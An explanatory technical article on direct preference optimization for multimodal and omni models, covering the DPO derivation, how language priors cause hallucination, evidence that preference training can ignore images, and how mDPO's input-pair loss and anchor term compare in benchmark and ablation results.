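# Direct preference optimization with modality-specific objectives: how it works and where it helps

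## Multimodal language models and direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO optimizes the same objective with a single loss function.

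Developers also apply DPO to multimodal models, which are language models that take images, video or audio as well as text. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that takes text, video and audio together is called an omni model. Developers usually want to reduce hallucination, which is when a model reports things the input does not contain. Ordinary DPO does this unreliably, because the loss can fall while the model learns little from the image or the sound. Researchers have therefore added modality-specific objectives, which are extra loss terms that reward the model for basing its answer on a particular input. Most of these terms copy the form of the DPO loss, and the main theoretical dispute about them concerns one step in the derivation of that loss.

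### How images and sound become tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maps each token to a vector called an embedding. All later computation runs on these vectors, so a model that accepts images must also turn each image into vectors of the same size.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this with very little machinery. Their model, LLaVA, passes the image through CLIP, an existing vision encoder, which produces a grid of feature vectors. A trained matrix then projects each feature vector into the space of word embeddings. The resulting image tokens stand in the same sequence as the tokens of the question, and the language model generates an answer one token at a time. If m is the image, q the question and y the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product over its tokens:

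$$\pi(y \mid m,q)=\prod_{i}\pi(y_i \mid m,q,y_{<i})$$

DPO works with the logarithm of this product, which is a sum over tokens.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 images with captions. Then they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written those examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

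Models encode sound in a similar way. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes an omni model that converts audio into a spectrogram (a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time) and encodes it into frames of about 40 milliseconds, or 25 a second. The vision encoder cuts images into patches 14 pixels wide and merges each two-by-two block of patch tokens into one. For video with a soundtrack, the model divides the recording into two-second chunks and puts each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens. Position codes record the time of every token, so a bark and the frame in which the dog opens its mouth have matching times.

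Newer models change quantities, such as the number of tokens per second, more than the overall scheme. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports a rate of 6.25 audio tokens per second, which reduces a ten-second clip from 250 tokens to about 63. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) adds a separate encoding of where sounds come from but still projects everything into one sequence ordered by time.

The language model receives image or audio tokens as context, but this design does not force its answer to depend on them. How much they affect the answer depends on training.

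### Language priors and hallucination

The language model inside a multimodal model has usually been trained extensively on text before it is trained on images. LLaVA starts from Vicuna, a text-only chat model, and Qwen2.5-Omni starts from the text model Qwen2.5. Both have therefore already learned which continuations of a sentence are likely before they receive any images. The tendency to give the answer that is likely from the text alone is called the language prior. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text.

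A language prior is usually helpful, since bananas in photographs usually are yellow, but it does harm when the picture departs from what the words suggest. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" under a photograph in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. The words favour "volleyball", and a model may fill that in despite the photograph. To measure the strength of the prior, they run the model without the image and divide the probability of its own guess by the sum of that probability and the probability of the correct word. If the model gave "volleyball" 0.6 and "soccer" 0.1 without the image, the score would be 0.86.

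Fang and colleagues tested whether such errors come from poor vision by asking separately whether soccer appears in each picture, whether the women play soccer, and whether the women play volleyball. Where the model had stuck to the wrong word, it still mostly confirmed that soccer appeared and that the women played it, but it mostly failed to deny that they played volleyball. Fang and colleagues conclude that a language prior can override evidence that the model has correctly recognised. However, the correct answer is "yes" to the soccer questions and "no" to the volleyball question, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce part of the same pattern.

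*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to 2017 work on visual question answering, which found that models could answer many test questions from the question text alone. The usual check is to withhold the image and ask again. If accuracy holds up, a model can do well on the test by guessing. If accuracy collapses, as it did on the questions that Singla and colleagues wrote, the questions require the image. But this check doesn't show how heavily the model relies on text when the image is present.

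There is less evidence on modalities other than images. *When Language Overrules* (2025) compares the attention (the internal weights that determine how much tokens influence one another) that models give to each text token and each non-text token. Text tokens received more in the image, video and audio settings it tested. Repeating the non-text tokens without adding content made the imbalance larger, so part of the effect may reflect how many redundant tokens a picture or recording produces. Low attention per token is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the picture.

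Omni models are also prone to cross-modal hallucination, in which a model reports something in one modality because another modality suggests it, such as a bark on the soundtrack because a dog is visible. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) attributes hallucination in models of language, vision and audio to over-reliance on the prior from a single modality and to spurious associations between modalities learned in training. Because barking accompanies dogs in most videos, a model can score well in training without using the soundtrack.

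### Deriving the DPO loss

Let x stand for the whole input. In a multimodal model x contains both the question and the image, video or sound, so x = (m, q). The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Suppose that some function r(x, y) measures how good y is as an answer to x. RLHF then looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

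averaged over the inputs in the training set. The left-hand term is the expected reward. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate, and β sets the price of separation. The penalty is there because a learned reward is only accurate near the kind of answers on which developers trained it, and because a model without the penalty can collapse into giving one high-reward answer.

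This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution over answers:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the minimum occurs when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π*. The optimal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to one.

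Nobody can compute the partition function, Z(x), for a real model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it requires a sum over every possible answer. Qwen2.5-Omni's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens allows about 3.5 quadrillion three-token answers.

Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward instead of the model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

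$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function corresponds to an optimal model, and the log-ratio between that model and the reference model recovers the reward up to a term that depends only on the input. For a model π_θ in training, the implicit reward of an answer is β log(π_θ/π_ref), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

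To connect rewards with data, DPO needs an assumption about how people choose between answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give one half.

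Substituting the expression for r puts β log Z(x) into both rewards. Both answers respond to the same x, so this term cancels in the subtraction. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also traces the cancellation to the difference of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any function of x alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model, so the missing term carries no information about which answer to a given input is better. All of this requires a shared input. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the terms do not cancel in general when the two images differ.

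What remains is the probability of the recorded preference in terms of two models whose outputs are easy to compute. Replacing the unknown optimum π* with π_θ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

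The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. According to Xiao and colleagues, DPO keeps two models in memory, compared with four for classic RLHF.

The multimodal version needs no new mathematics. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the input x with an image m and a question q, which are the same for both responses being compared. (Its reward formula has Z where the derivation gives β log Z, but the error makes no difference here because the term cancels.) We call this the response-pair loss below, since it compares two responses to one input.

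### What one training step does

Each gradient step on a preference pair raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with both changes scaled by β times σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin), called the gradient weight, is the probability that the model's implicit rewards assign to the wrong preference. It is near one for pairs the model orders wrongly and near zero for pairs with a large positive margin, so the wrongly ordered pairs change the model most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. Their appendix prints the weight with the sign reversed, but the formula in the body of the paper is correct.

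As an example, we can follow a single pair with β = 0.1, the default in the original paper. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, the loss is log 2 = 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.5. If training moves the log-ratio to +10 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected answer, the implicit rewards are +1 and −1, the margin is 2, and the loss falls to −log σ(2) = 0.127. The gradient weight falls to 0.119, so the pair has less than a quarter of its initial influence. If the margin instead fell to −2, the loss would be 2.127 and the weight 0.881.

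A log-ratio of +10 means that the answer has become about 22,000 times as probable. For an answer of 100 tokens, this is equivalent to a rise of about 10 percent in the probability of each token, so many small shifts in wording can produce a large margin. The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. A log-ratio of −10 for the chosen answer and −30 for the rejected one gives the same margin of 2 and the same loss of 0.127, although the chosen answer has become much less likely.

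### The tests for hallucination

Six tests recur in the research on modality-specific objectives.

| Test | Material | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench | 96 images with one question each | Quality of the answer from 0 to 6; share of answers with a hallucination |
| Object HalBench | Requests for detailed image descriptions | Share of descriptions with an invented object (CHAIR_s); share of mentioned objects that are invented (CHAIR_i) |
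| AMBER, generative task | 1,000 images to describe | A variant of CHAIR; coverage of the objects present; share of descriptions with a hallucination; overlap with typical human errors |
| HallusionBench | Yes/no questions on images, some of them edited to contradict familiar facts | Accuracy on single questions and on linked groups of questions |
| AVHBench | Videos with sound | Reports of sounds that only the picture suggests, and of objects that only the sound suggests |
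| Curse of Multi-Modalities (CMM) | Language, vision and audio | Errors from over-reliance on one modality and from spurious links between modalities |

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with human captions and object labels for the same image. If a description mentions eight objects and two are absent from the image, its CHAIR_i is 25 percent. The original CHAIR_s is calculated per sentence, but Wang and colleagues report it per response, on 300 instances. They request descriptions with eight different prompts, a set that *RLHF-V* (2023) introduced to make the scores more stable. Lower scores are better, but a model can lower both by saying less. AMBER's coverage score helps counter this because it falls when a description leaves out objects that are in the image.

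MMHalBench is the most widely quoted of these tests, but it is fragile. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) built it from eight types of question and twelve object topics, with GPT-4 as the judge. The judge doesn't see the image and works instead from a list of the objects in it and a human answer. Under the scoring rule given in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), any rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) checked a selection of verdicts by hand and disagreed with about 20 percent of them. The judge had passed some hallucinations as correct and marked some valid answers as hallucinations. Scores from different papers are also not strictly comparable, because the judge varies. *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, for example, uses GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and later model. The test has 96 questions, so a single changed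 verdict moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

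## Why preference training can ignore the image or the sound

In a multimodal preference pair, one answer is usually better because it fits the image or the sound. If a photograph shows two dogs, "two dogs" is the chosen answer and "three dogs" the rejected one, and nobody could label the pair correctly without looking at the photograph. But a model may learn to prefer the chosen answers from the text alone, for example if the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be longer or to mention things that nobody asked about. Wang and colleagues call this unconditional preference.

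### The no-image experiment

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deleting the images from the training data. They used ordinary DPO to train two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, one with images and one without. Both copies trained on the same 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of 80,000 pairs built from the answers of 12 multimodal models. On MMHalBench, the copy trained without images scored about the same or slightly better. More data did not help ordinary DPO, but it did help a modified loss that also compares images. Earlier papers mostly attributed the disappointing results of multimodal DPO to poor preference data, but Wang and colleagues argue that the loss itself is part of the problem.

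This experiment used a single small model, a small test and a fallible judge. It is also limited because DPO achieved very little even with the images. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered the hallucination rate from 0.58 to 0.56, a difference of about two answers. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object rose from 43.0 to 44.3 percent. Training without images only had to match a very small gain, so the experiment can't show how much of a large gain would survive without them.

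### How the loss falls without the image

In the worked example above, log-ratios of +10 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one brought the response-pair loss down from 0.693 to 0.127. That calculation uses only one photograph. Suppose the chosen answer would get the same log-ratio, and so the same implicit reward of +1, if an unrelated photograph replaced the original. A loss that keeps the answer fixed and compares the two photographs then has a margin of 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays at log 2 = 0.693.

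The gradient weight on each pair shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. Once the model can tell the two responses apart by their wording, the pair has little further influence on training, even if the model has learned nothing from the image. A cue that the model learns early can therefore keep it from learning one that takes longer.

Log-ratios measure change from the reference model, so a model whose log-ratios are equal for the right and wrong photographs can still respond to the image. If an answer was 50 times as probable with the right photograph as with the wrong one under the reference model, the same is true under the trained model. But training has also raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by the same factor for every photograph, which can outweigh the image's effect. In the example, that factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million.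 Suppose a new photograph shows three dogs, and the reference model makes "three dogs" a million times as probable as "two dogs". After training, "two dogs" would be 485 times as probable as "three dogs".

A push of this kind lowers the training loss only if it works across the dataset. Suppose the data also contain the three-dog photograph with the same question and the same two answers, but with the label reversed. A model that ignores the photographs has some margin t on one pair and −t on the other, so its average loss is

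$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(t)-\log\sigma(-t)\big]\;\ge\;\log 2$$

with equality only at t = 0. Text alone cannot reduce the loss on mirrored pairs like these. How serious the problem is in practice depends on how well the text predicts the label in real datasets.

### Tests on other datasets and newer models

In real datasets the text predicts the label very well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on the preference datasets VLFeedback (from the same group as Silkie), POVID and RLHF-V. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, and used a loss with the same form as DPO's, with the reward model's score in place of the implicit reward. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs for which the model scored the chosen answer higher.

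| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. Answer length explains only a little of the text-only models' accuracy, since they remained accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the test sets. In POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted. The insertions often describe things irrelevant to the question, so a text-only model can learn to spot them.

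These shortcuts work poorly on other datasets. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two. Li and colleagues then split these unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only model had ranked them correctly. The models trained with images were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some pairs are probably mislabelled or hard for any model, which would explain part of the gap, but its size suggests heavy reliance on the text. This is better evidence than the no-image experiment because it covers three datasets and needs no judge, though it concerns models that score answers rather than write them.

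Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the DPO comparison on a newer model. The closest experiments use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on geometry problems with either the original diagrams or blank images. The 3B model's average score on four visual mathematics tests rose from 39.7 percent to 44.7 percent after training with the diagrams and to 42.3 percent with blank images. The 7B model's average rose from 50.9 percent to 53.5 percent with the diagrams, 53.2 percent with blank images, and 54.2 percent when each problem came with a randomly chosen diagram.

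Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found much the same when training with gray images, which recovered about half of the normal gain at 3B and 78 percent at 7B. When they removed the images at test time, almost all of the gain disappeared, even for the models trained on gray images. So a model can learn nothing from images in training and still need them to answer. The no-image experiment therefore suggests that Bunny's training made little use of the images, but it doesn't by itself show that the trained model ignores images when it answers.

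Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, tested that second claim more directly. They added heavy noise to 100 images and found that the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5, after preference training, fell by only 9 percent. We can't attribute this small drop to preference training without knowing how much the same noise lowered the model's accuracy before that training.

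Ye and colleagues also built a task that a model could not solve from text alone. The images were plots of labelled points, with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Most plots came in two versions with different answers to the same question. With the same algorithm and kind of reward as before, a 7B model improved from 42.5 to 74.0 percent on unfamiliar plots after 30 training steps, while training on gray images produced essentially no gain. After 100 steps, the model trained on the real plots reached 87.5 percent. Adding a caption that contained the answer to each training question cut the gain by nearly two thirds, even though the images were still there. This is strong evidence that the model failed to learn from images because it could earn the reward without them. Ye and colleagues did not test DPO, but the argument about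 mirrored pairs gives a reason to expect the same result with DPO.

A repeat with DPO might also produce too small a gain to compare, which was the original problem. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, applied ordinary DPO to a 2B model from the newer Qwen3-VL family. Invented objects fell from 8.3 percent of all objects mentioned to 7.3 percent when an automatic check labelled the pairs, and to 8.2 percent when the labels were random.

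### Three failures and whether a preference loss could repair them

A model may be unable to perceive the evidence, may perceive it without using it, or may answer from the wrong modality. Researchers often conflate these three failures, but preference training is more promising for some than for others.

Perception fails when, for example, one of the two dogs is so small that the vision encoder doesn't capture it. If no trace of the dog reaches the language model, a preference loss that trains only the language model cannot recover it, and can at best make the answers more cautious. Preference training is more likely to help if the information reaches the language model but is interpreted poorly there. Ye and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen throughout the plot experiment, so the positions of the points must already have been in the image tokens.

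Preference training can also damage perception. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes training SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small vision-language model, as a reward model for image generation. Training on preference pairs alone reduced the model's accuracy on visual understanding tests from 76.1 to 69.4 percent. Adding another type of training pair brought it back up to 73.6 percent without reducing preference accuracy.

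When Fang and colleagues showed models a beach photograph, the models confirmed that the women were playing soccer but still completed the caption with "volleyball", so they perceived the evidence without using it. A preference loss seems best suited to this kind of failure, because the model already has the information and training only has to change how much it affects the answer. The response-pair loss will do this reliably only where the text does not reveal which response is preferred. MMHalBench has twelve questions with a false premise about the image, which a model can correct only by using the image. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score on these questions from 0.83 to 1.50 out of 6, while their loss with image comparisons raised it to 4.17. Twelve questions is a very small sample, and the scores do not show whether a model failed to perceive the evidence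 or failed to use it.

In the wrong-modality failure, a model answers a question about the sound from the picture, such as reporting a bark because the picture shows a dog. The model may have recognized the picture correctly. Rewarding it for relying on the picture could make this error more common, so the correction has to depend on which modality the question is about.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 pairs in which the text and image conflicted. The chosen answer was factual, and the rejected answer followed the misleading image. On a separate set of conflicts, the trained model followed misleading images less often overall, but the effect depended on the order of the text and image in the input. In one order the image became less dominant, and in the other the text became more dominant. Preference training can evidently change which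 modality a model relies on, but a balanced result would probably require pairs that penalise following misleading text as well as misleading images.

### Which modality models favour

Developers also need to know which modality a model already favours. Studies of vision-language models have mostly found that text dominates, but most of the omni models that Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Text-Dominance* favoured the image. They gave ten models 1,000 examples in which a sentence, an image and a sound each pointed to a different answer, and the models had to choose the answer that best described what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten chose the image's answer more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 82 percent of the time. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose the text's answer 52 percent of the time. Every model chose the sound's answer less than 21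 percent of the time, and most chose it 10 percent of the time or less.

These preferences can change with the combination of inputs. When Yan and colleagues presented only a sentence and an image, all ten models favoured the image, including the two that had favoured text before. The wording may matter too. The text was one short statement, and asking what an example is "mainly about" could lead a model to describe the picture. No answer was wrong, so the rates measure preference rather than error.

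To connect preference with error, Yan and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state at one layer, to predict which modality the model would favour. The probes did little better than chance in the first 30 percent of layers, and their accuracy rose sharply between 40 and 70 percent of the way through. Accuracy peaked at about 90 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

They then applied the best probe for each of three models to existing hallucination tests, without retraining it. When a model hallucinated, the probe usually gave a higher probability to the interfering modality, such as the picture in a question about sound. The standard measure of such a detector is the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one; guessing scores 50 percent. The probes averaged 94 percent on POPE, which tests whether objects are present in an image,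 and scored between 72 and 89 percent on the audio-visual questions of AVHBench. Probes from the first layer scored about 50 percent.

Yan and colleagues describe modality preference as a cause of hallucination, but their results show only a correlation. The correct answer to every question in the detection test was "no", so any internal signal that the model was about to answer "yes" would also have scored well. A stronger test would be to change the preference inside the model and check whether the hallucinations also changed.

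## Preference losses that compare inputs instead of answers

To counter unconditional preference, Wang and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the image. For example, training compares the probability of "two dogs" given a photograph of two dogs with the probability of the same words given an image that fits them less well. The question and answer are identical, so only the image distinguishes the two cases. Their method, mDPO, adds this comparison to the response-pair loss, along with a term that discourages the chosen answer from becoming less likely during training.

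### The three terms of mDPO

Let m_w be the chosen image, which fits the answer, and m_l the rejected image, which fits it less well. Wang and colleagues make the rejected image by cropping the chosen one, and other methods use noise, edits or different photographs. The input-pair loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{input}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right)$$

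This loss has the same form as the response-pair loss, except that both ratios use the chosen answer and the image differs between them. Researchers disagree about whether it still follows from the theory behind DPO, because the partition functions for two different images do not generally cancel.

The remaining term is the reward anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\delta\right)$$

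Here δ is a target for the chosen answer's implicit reward, and mDPO sets δ to zero. Wang and colleagues added the anchor because DPO training often made the chosen answer less likely, which the response-pair loss permits.

mDPO minimises the plain sum of the response-pair loss, the input-pair loss and the anchor. To see what the sum does, write a for the implicit reward of the chosen answer with the chosen image, b for that of the rejected answer with the chosen image, and c for that of the chosen answer with the rejected image. With δ = 0, the loss for one example is

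$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b)-\log\sigma(a-c)-\log\sigma(a)$$

All three terms push a up. The response-pair loss also pushes b down, and the input-pair loss pushes c down. At the start of training, every reward is zero and every gradient weight is 0.5, so the upward push on a has a total weight of 1.5, while the downward pushes on b and c each have a weight of 0.5. Raising a and c by the same amount leaves the input-pair loss unchanged, so the model can lower that loss only by treating the two images differently.

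But the input-pair loss can also fall without the model becoming more likely to answer correctly when it sees the original image. Suppose that, with β = 0.1, the log-ratio of "two dogs" stays at 0 for the original photograph and drops to −20 for the cropped one. The margin is then 2 and the input-pair loss is 0.127, but the model may only have learned to recognise damaged images and avoid giving definite answers about them. Log-ratios of −10 and −30 would give the same loss, even though the correct answer would have become less likely with the original photograph too.

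The anchor penalises that last outcome. Its loss is 0.313 at a log-ratio of +10 for the chosen image, 0.693 at 0, and 1.313 at −10. Wang and colleagues describe the anchor as forcing the reward to be positive, but it only favours a positive reward, and the other loss terms can outweigh it. The anchor also contains no rejected image, so it does not stop the model from lowering c. A model can also lower the anchor loss without using the image, by making the chosen answer more likely for every image.

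### What mDPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same 10,000 Silkie pairs, once with DPO and once with mDPO, using the same training settings.

| Measure | Bunny at start | Bunny, DPO | Bunny, mDPO | LLaVA at start | LLaVA, DPO | LLaVA, mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| MMHalBench answers with a hallucination (%) | 58 | 56 | 42 | 57 | 65 | 54 |
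| Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object (%) | 43.0 | 44.3 | 27.0 | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 64.9 | 58.9 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| AMBER coverage of objects present (%) | 75.6 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 52.4 |

mDPO beat DPO on every hallucination measure in the table, for both models. The improvement on MMHalBench is uneven, though. The twelve questions with a false premise, on which Bunny improved most, are an eighth of the test, but they account for about half of mDPO's overall lead over DPO. On questions about the attributes of objects, Bunny scored 3.92 before any preference training and 3.08 after mDPO. For LLaVA, the hallucination rate on MMHalBench ended up only three points below where it started, which is about three answers.

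Bunny's object coverage fell by 8.2 points, so part of its gain may come from mentioning fewer objects, but probably not all of it. Bunny's score on AMBER's variant of CHAIR, which measures the share of mentioned objects that are invented, fell from 9.8 to 4.9 percent. Mentioning fewer objects lowers that share only if the model drops invented objects at a higher rate than real ones. LLaVA is better evidence, because its hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 10 points while its coverage rose slightly. Ordinary DPO gave LLaVA higher coverage than mDPO did, but it hardly reduced hallucinated descriptions.

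Wang and colleagues also asked domain experts to compare Bunny's MMHalBench answers after DPO and after mDPO. The experts judged the mDPO answer as good or better on 89 percent of the questions and the DPO answer better on 11 percent. The 89 percent includes ties, so it may make mDPO's advantage look larger than it is.

A retraining by another group gave a more mixed result. Liu and colleagues, who developed a rival method called SymMPO, trained LLaVA-1.5 with DPO and mDPO on 21,400 of their own preference pairs. mDPO raised the 7B model's MMHalBench score from DPO's 2.44 to 2.71, and its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 71.3 to 80.6 percent. On Object HalBench, however, 19.9 percent of its descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 12.9 percent after DPO. The 13B model showed the same pattern, with 20.9 percent after mDPO and 15.4 percent after DPO. (Both methods were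 still far better than the untrained models, which were above 50 percent.)

Liu and colleagues suspect that their training pairs are noisy, since they built them from automatic captions, which tend to miss fine visual detail. That could explain why all methods struggle with detailed descriptions, but DPO trained on the same captions, so noise doesn't by itself explain why DPO did better. DPO may have made the descriptions shorter or more cautious, which would improve its Object HalBench score, but we can't tell without a coverage score for these models. Whatever the cause, mDPO's advantage over DPO on this test depends on the training data.

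### Which term does the work

mDPO differs from DPO by two terms, so its results alone don't show that comparing images is what helps. Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn and retrained Bunny.

| Training loss | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Response-pair loss only (DPO) | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and input-pair loss | 2.50 | 34.3 |
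| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the input-pair loss matters more, and it has the larger effect on both tests. But the two terms seem to work much better together. The anchor alone raised the MMHalBench score by 0.08 and the input-pair loss alone by 0.22, while both together raised it by 0.68. On Object HalBench, the separate improvements of 4 and 10 points add up to nearly as much as the combined improvement of 17.

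This makes sense because each term has a weakness on its own. The input-pair loss can fall because the answer becomes less likely with the rejected image, and the anchor can fall because the answer becomes more likely with every image. The easiest way to lower both together is to make the answer more likely specifically with the image it fits. I consider this explanation plausible but not established, since it rests on one 3B model and a test of 96 questions.

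Two later papers, one by Liu and colleagues and the other *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* by Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), also removed the anchor from their methods. The second paper's method, IC-VCO, shows the model both images at once and specifies which one to answer about. Both papers' methods compare two answers to the same input instead of using the input-pair loss, so their results concern the anchor in DPO-style training more generally.

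| Method and model | Measure | Full method | Without the anchor | Without the next most important term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHalBench score | 2.89 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| IC-VCO, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | Average over five tests | 63.35 | 61.15 | 62.69 |

In both SymMPO and IC-VCO, removing the anchor worsened results on the listed measure more than removing any other single term. In SymMPO, removing the loss that compares answers across the two images lowered the MMHalBench score only to 2.53. The anchor therefore contributes substantially to both methods, although they apply it more widely than mDPO does. SymMPO anchors the correct answer for each image, and IC-VCO has separate anchors for its single-image and two-image inputs.

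The detailed scores from Deng and colleagues suggest that the anchor protects abilities that relative losses can erode. Before preference training, their model scored 79.97 on AMBER's attribute questions and 92.01 on the object-existence questions in CRPE, a test of object recognition and relations between objects. Ordinary DPO lowered these scores to 78.16 and 89.35. IC-VCO without the anchor lowered them similarly, to 77.81 and 89.83, while the full method raised them to 82.24 and 94.15. Removing the anchor hardly changed accuracy on HallusionBench, where DPO had done no damage. This pattern may not hold for every model, because DPO did not lower either score on the second model they trained, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and they ran the ablation only on the first.

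The anchor did not help everywhere. SymMPO scored 36.2 without it and 34.8 with it on MMStar, a test of general multimodal ability.

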